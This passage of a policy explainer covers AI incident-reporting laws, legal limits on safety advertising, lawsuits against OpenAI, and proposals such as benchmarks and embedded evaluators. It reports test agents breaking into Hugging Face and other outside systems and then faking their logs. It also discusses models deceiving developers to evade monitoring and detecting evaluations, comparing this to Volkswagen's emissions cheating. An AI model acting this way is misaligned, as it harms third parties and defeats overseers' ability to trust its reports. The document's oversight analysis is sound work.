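- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

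The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the rule on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined that rule's conditions soon after the disclosure. One condition is that the behavior occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. This was arguably met, because ExploitGym was a test but wasn't designed to make models attack a real company. They were less sure about deception, because nothing published by then showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Catastrophic risk looked hardest to establish, because an attack like this one is far from causing 50 deaths.

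On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official from the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". About two weeks later, METR and Redwood reported that agents had faked their logs. This finding makes deception much easier to argue, but leaves open the question about catastrophic risk. As Arnold and Llerena point out, incident reports are supposed to produce this sort of information, so a law shouldn't require a developer to have it before the developer must report.

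The office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some limit is reasonable, because officials who received notices about every test run in which a model misbehaved would soon stop reading them. But the definition also excludes events that most people would want a regulator to know about. Mission Local reports that the definition did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

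The suicides that Musk and OpenAI argue about would normally fall outside it too. A death after months of conversation with a chatbot involves no stolen weights and would be hard to classify as a loss of control. State files are therefore unlikely to show whether ChatGPT or Grok has the worse record.

### The reporting rules in December 2026

| Rule | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the public gets | In force? |
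|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same four | Developers of frontier models, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 | No; starts 1 January 2027 |
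| Illinois SB 315 | The same four | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Yearly anonymised summary, by January 2029 | No; starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the European AI Office and sometimes national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No public register of these reports | Yes, since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
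| EU Code of Practice | The Act's categories, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Companies that signed the code, to the same authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No public register | Yes, for signatories |

All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority.

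The reports can be very brief. California asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where the public can also report incidents. California and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both exempt the reports from public-records requests. California's first yearly summary could be empty even though models from at least three developers got into outside companies' systems in 2026.

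The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's new office can write rules requiring further information after an incident. The state can also fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to report, and up to $3 million for later ones. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate, so bad publicity will probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

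Europe's rules come closest to covering both kinds of harm in this dispute. The Act presumes that a model is risky enough to be covered if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under the code, signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. The attack on Hugging Face fits the cybersecurity category far better than it fits anything in SB 53, and a suicide could qualify as a death involving the model. It is less clear how the rules apply to an unreleased prototype in an American company's internal test. Any report would go to the AI Office confidentially, so outsiders can't infer from public silence that a company had nothing to report.

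President Trump has tried to discourage the state laws. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). States that defy the order risk losing federal money for broadband, Government Technology reports. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York finalised its law in March 2026 and Illinois followed in July. As of September there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

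A federal reporting rule could still replace the state ones with less conflict. All three laws let a developer report under an equivalent federal standard once the state has approved it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that set up voluntary government review of new models as a possible first step, but the order would have to be developed into an actual reporting regime.

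### Voluntary channels

Developers also share information voluntarily. Since February 2025, the OECD has run the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which publishes companies' answers to a common questionnaire about managing risk. Readers can learn how a company says it handles incidents, but the framework isn't a log of the incidents themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities. A company is more likely to give a warning if it can tell its competitors through the forum without alerting reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers, but its customers don't see the warning either.

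On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security and promised to share alerts about serious incidents (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The agreement has no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so members can't count on hearing about failures at two of the largest developers.

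### Records built from the news

Because there is no official record, researchers use databases built largely from press reports. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which started in 2020. Its editors group articles about the same event into one incident and list the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed. The OECD's monitor is more automated. It scans news worldwide and uses AI to sort stories into incidents, hazards (events that could have led to harm) and background information.

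Both are useful for finding examples and spotting recurring kinds of failure, but they can't be used to rank companies because they only list events that have made the news. The intrusions by Claude would have been missing from both until Anthropic published them, since even the victims it reached hadn't noticed. Musk's accusation against ChatGPT, however, has its own entry in the OECD monitor. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views, but a researcher who downloads a count for each company could easily overlook that warning.

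It is also unclear what counts as one incident. OpenAI's breach could be one incident, five if each of the other accounts is counted separately, or 700 if each attacking agent is. Anthropic's first disclosure covers three incidents, six test runs or, for the PyPI package alone, 15 computers. Anthropic reported six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, though the search turned out to be incomplete. OpenAI's July post has no comparable figure, so even these two well-documented cases can't be compared as rates.

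### What aviation does with near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

Two years later the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in reports, and NASA removes identifying details before adding them to a public database. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, except over accidents and crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported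 it within ten days.

AI developers had a case similar to the United warning in 2026. Claude had been getting into real systems since January, and OpenAI had noticed irregular activity by May, but Anthropic says its review began with OpenAI's public announcement in July. An earlier confidential warning might have led Anthropic to the open connection sooner. This is the best argument for a shared system, and it holds even if no one knows which company is safer.

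Such a system would be little help to a customer who does want to know. NASA cautions that its database can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report. If customers ranked companies by these reports anyway, the most candid company would lose business, and its managers would soon report less. Incidents could then stay hidden. Anthropic's review, for example, found intrusions that could otherwise have stayed unknown indefinitely.

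Aviation can keep near misses confidential without hiding crashes from passengers because the National Transportation Safety Board separately investigates accidents, names the airline and publishes its findings.

### Proposals for AI

Several proposals would widen the duty to report. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected events, security failures and signs of advanced hacking or biological skills in a model, even if no one has been hurt. They also want the duty to cover models that only the developer's own staff can use, since these are often the most capable and have the fewest safeguards. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice during an emergency and explain later, and could report less urgent events periodically. Regulators would need the power to demand missing details, such as how secure the sandbox was and whether similar events had happened before.

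OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after its own cybersecurity incidents, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The request may be sincere, and it also suits OpenAI's interests, because a company that has already been embarrassed by disclosing incidents gains from a rule that makes its competitors disclose theirs.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, is less critical of the existing law. It describes the law as a first step meant to generate evidence for later policy, an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had set out before the law passed. But it agrees that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

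How much the public should see is still an open question. Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. They also praise the outside experts who publicly analysed the Hugging Face breach, but those experts could do so only because they knew whose models were involved. Anonymity is also harder to preserve in AI than in aviation, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Thousands of crews might have written a given report about a missed altitude, but anyone who follows the industry would recognise OpenAI in a report of a swarm of agents attacking a model-hosting platform.

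It would help to borrow aviation's distinction between near misses, which are reported confidentially, and accidents, which are reported publicly. OpenAI could then have reported an odd log entry in May to a confidential body that passed the warning on to other developers. Once its models had broken into Hugging Face, a public report would have had to name the company. The distinction would have to depend on something an outsider can verify, such as unauthorised access to somebody else's computers. If it depended on whether a model had been "deceptive", companies would have a strong incentive to classify their accidents as near misses.

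## What does the law do about false or unproven safety claims?

A company can report an accident to the state in confidence and still tell the public that its products are the safest on sale. Other laws limit what it may say, but they apply different tests. Three claims illustrate the differences: "safety is our priority", "industry-leading protections" and "our model fails half as often as theirs".

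### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. State laws are similar. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on a test under which an advertisement can also break the law by what it leaves out.

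Since 1984, the FTC's written policy has required companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If an ad says "tests prove" a claim, the advertiser must have tests that prove it. If an ad doesn't say what evidence supports the claim, the FTC decides how much is needed by considering what experts would expect, how much the evidence would cost and how much harm a false claim could do. A company with no evidence breaks the rule even if its claim turns out to be true.

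In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said an independent test found it was only 53% accurate. An advertised jailbreak score would be the same sort of claim.

The rule doesn't apply to puffery, meaning boasts so vague that no reasonable buyer would take them as fact. "Safety is our priority" is probably puffery, because it is hard to imagine a test that would disprove it.

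"Our model fails half as often as theirs" is a factual claim and needs careful evidence. Suppose a company tries 1,000 requests on each model and counts 20 failures for its own and 40 for its rival's. If the results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the failure rates runs from about 0.29 to 0.85. The company has good evidence that its model fails less often on those requests, but not that it fails half as often. It could safely advertise the two counts and describe the test.

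### When a competitor sues

The Lanham Act, the main US trademark law, also lets a company sue a competitor whose advertising misrepresents either company's products. Customers can't sue under it. The company suing has to show that the statement is false or misleading, that it matters to buyers, and that it has hurt or will probably hurt the company's sales or reputation. Showing that the advertiser lacks evidence for the claim isn't normally enough, though it would be for the FTC. But if the advertisement cites tests, the company suing can prove the claim false by showing that those tests don't support it.

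Pizza Hut sued Papa John's under the act over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 an appeals court held that the slogan was puffery on its own, but became misleading once Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't proved that the claim influenced customers. A court might likewise treat "industry-leading protections" as puffery unless it appeared next to a table of rivals' scores, where it could be read as a factual claim.

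### Comparisons in Europe

EU Directive 2006/114/EC allows an advertisement to compare a product with a competitor's only if the comparison is objective and covers features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. The comparison also mustn't be misleading or denigrate the competitor. A court can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the advertiser doesn't supply it.

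In a 2006 case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a comparison is "verifiable" only if the advertisement lists the details behind it or tells readers where and how they can examine them. xAI would have difficulty meeting this requirement for its claim that Grok reports its work more honestly than GPT-5.5 and Claude, because it keeps the test private. To challenge the claim, OpenAI or Anthropic would first have to persuade a court that a model card is advertising. The directive defines advertising broadly, covering any representation that a business makes to promote a sale, but a technical report is a borderline case.

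The directive also covers advertisements that identify a competitor by implication. "Industry-leading protections" names no competitor, but there are so few leading AI developers that a court might decide readers know which companies are meant.

### California's rule on catastrophic risk

SB 53, the California law that requires incident reports, also bars developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

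The part of SB 53 about frameworks matters more for safety marketing, because a company's own records can contradict its claim that it follows its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and that the requirement applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute shows a weakness in the rule, since it is harder to catch a company breaking a loosely written framework.

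SB 53 doesn't cover most of the safety claims customers hear. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is so high that falsely calling a chatbot safe for teenagers wouldn't normally violate it.

### What investors are told

US securities law is strictest about prospectuses. A company that sells shares is liable for an important misstatement or misleading omission in its prospectus, even if the mistake was innocent. For most other statements, investors who sue for fraud must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. An opinion can also be misleading if the company doesn't hold it or conceals facts that undercut it.

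After one of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 2018, Boeing called the model "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Boeing of knowing by then that part of the flight-control software posed a safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million to settle in 2022 without admitting or denying the accusation. Although the statement sounds like puffery, it was allegedly misleading because Boeing had specific information about the problem. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it told investors that a model was its safest yet while withholding a test result that showed the opposite.

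Promises are harder to challenge. "We will stop development" doesn't become a lie just because the company later changes its mind. Investors would have to show that the company never meant to stop, or had already decided not to. Anthropic's safety language has been subject to the stricter prospectus rule since its shares went on sale in November.

| Law | "Safety is our priority" | "Industry-leading protections" | "Our model fails half as often as theirs" |
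|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer law | Probably puffery | Depends on the context | Needs good evidence beforehand |
| Lanham Act | Probably puffery | Depends on the context | A competitor can sue if it is false and harmful |
| EU comparative-advertising directive | Not a comparison | Covered if readers can tell which competitors are meant | Allowed if fair, representative and open to checking |
| SB 53 | Probably too vague | Covered only if it concerns catastrophic risk | Covered only if the failures concern catastrophic risk |
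| US securities law | Usually too vague | Risky if the company knows of contrary facts | Risky if false and important to investors |

### Florida's suit

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Sam Altman personally. According to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, the complaint opens by replying "Not so" to an image of OpenAI's parental controls page, which describes ChatGPT as "Built with safety in mind".

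In its complaint, the state also calls other statements misleading, including OpenAI's claims that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and that safety was core to its mission, and Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed to test its products adequately, and that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm didn't mention that it makes mistakes. It also alleges that the chatbot's use of "I" is deceptive.

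OpenAI could plausibly argue that the statement about its mission is puffery. "Safe by default" is much riskier, because it concerns a particular group of users and setting, and parents might rely on it. A court would still have to compare the claim with the product at the time. Some of Florida's evidence comes from researchers who posed as teenagers and obtained detailed plans for drug use and self-injury. They published their findings in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls, so the findings are weaker evidence about later versions.

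Florida wants damages, a permanent ban on misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. At the maximum rate, 37,500 violations would total $375 million, and the complaint says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida.

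The courts have spent months deciding which of them should hear the case. By July it was in federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, bar minors in Florida from using it, and block new models that lack independent guardrails. The request was apparently still pending in early December.

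A 2025 shooting at Florida State University features in the state's complaint and in private suits against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argues in the private suits that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT isn't legally a product. OpenAI also argues that freedom of speech protects it, which a victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. These arguments could help OpenAI against Florida's claims about ChatGPT's design, but they are much weaker against the deception claims, which concern what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, because the US constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising.

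### The eight states' suits

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints, and the states share the same lawyers. The eight suits are therefore not eight independent assessments of the evidence.

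The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. They say it maintained a façade of safety through its largely abandoned nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and an app rating that presented ChatGPT as suitable from age 12 or 13. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety. The allegation about the pledge should be the easiest to judge, since OpenAI's records would show how much computing power its safety researchers received.

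According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a repost from the newsletter Platformer, the states want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values, which goes far beyond correcting an advertisement.

OpenAI answered with its own comparative safety claim, saying it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that "many other AI products lack". The first phrase is probably puffery, but the second is factual and easy to check, at least for features such as parental controls. Thousands of products use AI, so OpenAI could truthfully say that many lack parental controls even if Claude, Gemini and Grok all had better ones than ChatGPT. A parent may still take the claim to mean that ChatGPT is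 safer for a teenager than its main competitors, and OpenAI gave no evidence for that in its statement.

OpenAI added that no system can be perfect and that rules should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, also reports OpenAI's figure that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but this average gives little information about the few who confide in it for hours.

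OpenAI may have a better argument in the timing, since it introduced a version for teenagers in August and Fortune notes that all the allegations might concern earlier events. But Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

The suits follow a strategy that has already worked against Meta. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on the company for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge ordered a further $567 million in relief in August. As of early December, no court had ruled on whether the allegations against OpenAI were true.

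### Other regulators

More states have followed. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. In November, California's attorney general accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and called the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

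Federal agencies have done less, and none appears to have brought a case against a leading AI developer over a safety claim. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions, but the order was for a study and did not accuse them of wrongdoing. The SEC penalised two investment advisers in 2024 for exaggerating their use of AI, but those cases did not involve safety claims.

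The advertising industry's own watchdogs seem not to have ruled on an AI developer's safety claim either. The main American body, the National Advertising Division, reviewed claims by Apple and Microsoft in 2025, but those were about which AI features were available and how much time an assistant saved.

### Why competitors haven't sued

No AI developer seems to have sued another for false advertising about safety, although AI companies are willing to sue each other. In 2025, xAI sued OpenAI twice, once over alleged theft of trade secrets and once over OpenAI's partnership with Apple.

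One reason is that few safety claims make good targets for a lawsuit. Most compare a model with the company's own earlier models or with an unnamed "industry". Musk did name a competitor when he contrasted ChatGPT with Grok, but he was testifying, and witnesses generally can't be sued over their testimony.

xAI's honesty test is a better target, because it names products and gives scores. Even so, OpenAI would have to show that the test doesn't support the ranking and that the claim cost it business or reputation. Amodei has said that responsible practices attract customers only "sometimes". If that is true across the industry, lost sales would be hard to prove.

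Suing a rival would also expose the company that sues to scrutiny, so it carries much more risk than a post on X, which costs nothing. If OpenAI sued xAI, xAI's lawyers could demand OpenAI's records of agents that misreported their work, and the states now suing OpenAI would have access to anything that came out at trial. xAI would face the same problem over Grok's sexual images if it sued OpenAI.

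American mobile phone companies regularly challenge each other's claims about coverage and reliability. Outside firms test every network, so a company can find out whether it would win before it complains.

### Would liability make companies say less about risk?

AI companies have reason to fear that candour will be used against them. Florida's complaint cites Altman's and OpenAI's own warnings about human extinction as evidence that they knew ChatGPT was dangerous. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that one version of GPT-4o had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". The eight states cite what OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face break-in. In its request for an injunction, Florida argued that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" by publicly endorsing restraints on themselves.

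Something similar happened to Nike. In 2002 California's highest court allowed an activist to sue the company under consumer law over its public statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report and settled in 2003 for $1.5 million. It resumed reporting in 2005 with a report that named the factories.

Liability for boasts about safety largely deters only those made without evidence. A company that can't support a claim such as "fails half as often" loses nothing legitimate by leaving it out, and a company with good evidence can publish the claim. Companies can also be sued for staying silent about dangers, and Florida's claims against OpenAI include failing to warn users. Companies that issue a prospectus have a further reason to describe risks in full.

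But the reply doesn't cover admissions. A company that investigates an accident and publishes its findings may give its opponents their best evidence, even if the findings are well supported. It still has some reason to investigate, because it is liable for what it should have known, but a plaintiff will find it harder to prove what a company should have known than to quote what it published.

American courts already deal with part of this problem. If a company repairs a product after an accident, plaintiffs generally can't use the repair to prove that the product was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Most federal courts don't extend that protection to a company's own report on what went wrong.

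## Which reforms would make safety claims comparable?

Courts deal with one company's claims at a time, often long after customers have relied on them. Several groups have proposed ways to give buyers comparable evidence before they choose a product. The proposals range from a checklist for reporting tests to outside examiners who work inside the companies.

### A checklist for test reports

The easiest reform would standardise how companies report their tests without changing the tests themselves. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed such a standard after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological weapons skills and has 28 criteria in six groups.

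| Group | What a developer has to report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test concerns; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions; scoring method; origin and quality control of the grading criteria; who or what did the grading, and how well it agreed with other graders |
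| Set-up of the model | Exact version; safeguards active during the test; techniques for getting the model to do its best |
| Performance | Average or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Scores of human experts, with their recruitment and working conditions, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; what result would have overturned it; a forecast for coming models; time allowed for studying the results before release; notable disagreements |

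*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored three company reports from spring 2025, chosen partly for their detail, and all three fell well short of its criteria. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. In these reports, no company gave a sample question or said what result would have changed its mind.

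All three scorers had helped write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria they tallied, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, so a company could have improved its own report a good deal by copying its competitors.

One missing detail can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI tested o3 and an earlier model, o1, on troubleshooting virology experiments by asking them to pick one correct answer from a list, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed this recommendation because SecureBio hadn't yet published it, but a reader of OpenAI's report might well have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

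STREAM would help only with claims based on test results, and only partly. As McCaslin and colleagues say, it addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. Two companies could meet all the criteria that apply to them using different tests, so a buyer could understand both scores but not compare them.

### One test for everyone

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, launched a common benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024 to address that problem. It covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and help with weapons (Ghosh, Frase, Williams and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). MLCommons wrote 12,000 requests that developers can practise on and kept another 12,000 secret for the official test. AI judges mark the answers. Each system then gets a grade, mostly by comparison with a reference based on small open models.

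| Grade | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of all answers |
| Very good | Less than half as many as the reference |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times as many |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times as many |
| Poor | More than three times as many |

At launch, Claude 3.5 received a rating of "very good" and GPT-4o received "good", while no system received "excellent". This is a proper comparison by a consortium that sells neither product, although several of its members are AI developers.

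The grades are too coarse for some claims. Two systems graded "good" can differ threefold in how often they give harmful answers, while a system that barely earns "very good" may be almost identical to one that barely misses it. So a company couldn't use its grade to claim that its model fails half as often as a rival's. The top grade also allows only about 12 harmful answers in 12,000. If the judges wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless answers, a system that gave no harmful answers would still have 24 counted against it and miss the grade.

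Car safety ratings can be checked against deaths in real crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has found that drivers of cars rated "good" in one of its frontal tests are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". A similar study of AILuminate's ratings would need data from developers on the harm their products cause.

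The institute has also seen carmakers build for the test. In 2012 it introduced a crash in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars accordingly. In 2016 it crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating. Only one would have earned the same rating on that side. The institute responded by rating the passenger side too.

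AI developers could similarly train a model to refuse requests that resemble the practice set. Keeping half the requests secret helps against memorised answers, but the secret half covers the same hazards in much the same style. The first version of AILuminate also tested single requests, so a developer could earn a good grade without fixing how its chatbot behaves after weeks of conversation with a suicidal teenager. MLCommons would have to keep adding new kinds of test, as the crash testers did, and accept that grades from different years aren't comparable.

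Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse for AI models than for cars in crash tests, because a car can't detect a crash test and change how it performs. Emissions tests are a closer parallel. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory tests and cut emissions only while the tests were running.

### Examiners inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, long before release. Its example is the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the models internally. Neither a checklist nor a common benchmark would have warned the public about it. With employee-level access, evaluators could also check claims about a company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every model its staff use.

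METR had previously reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on weaker terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it asked for no redactions. On 15 October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff now work there and that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions. The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

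OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms of these arrangements differ.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected internal tests |
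| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |
| Publication | Conclusions, without a veto, and whether redactions affected them | Two reports, with an account of what limited them | One report, which can't include results on internal-only models |

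Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see findings that aren't made public.

METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the four agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable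 to an employee's, though it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

METR's early results from Anthropic suggest that the arrangement can produce real disagreement, including doubts that a company has little incentive to publish about itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

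In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was allowed to report this, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on METR's word, which is better than having to take it on Anthropic's.

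None of this yet allows a comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI. METR asked how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and it will ask OpenAI a different question, about one training run. Measures to protect trade secrets could also make comparison harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the parties discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR could still send separate teams with identical questions if both companies agreed to answer them.

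### Audits with levels

An auditor needs a definite claim to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to confirm or refute. Apollo is following this plan at OpenAI, where it will examine four claims. One is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", meaning they haven't tried to undermine the company's control over them. A single well-documented attempt in OpenAI's logs would refute this claim.

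In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature. She argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that a wider group can work out the standards. That would be difficult if companies redacted most of the useful evidence, even if a trusted evaluator had seen it.

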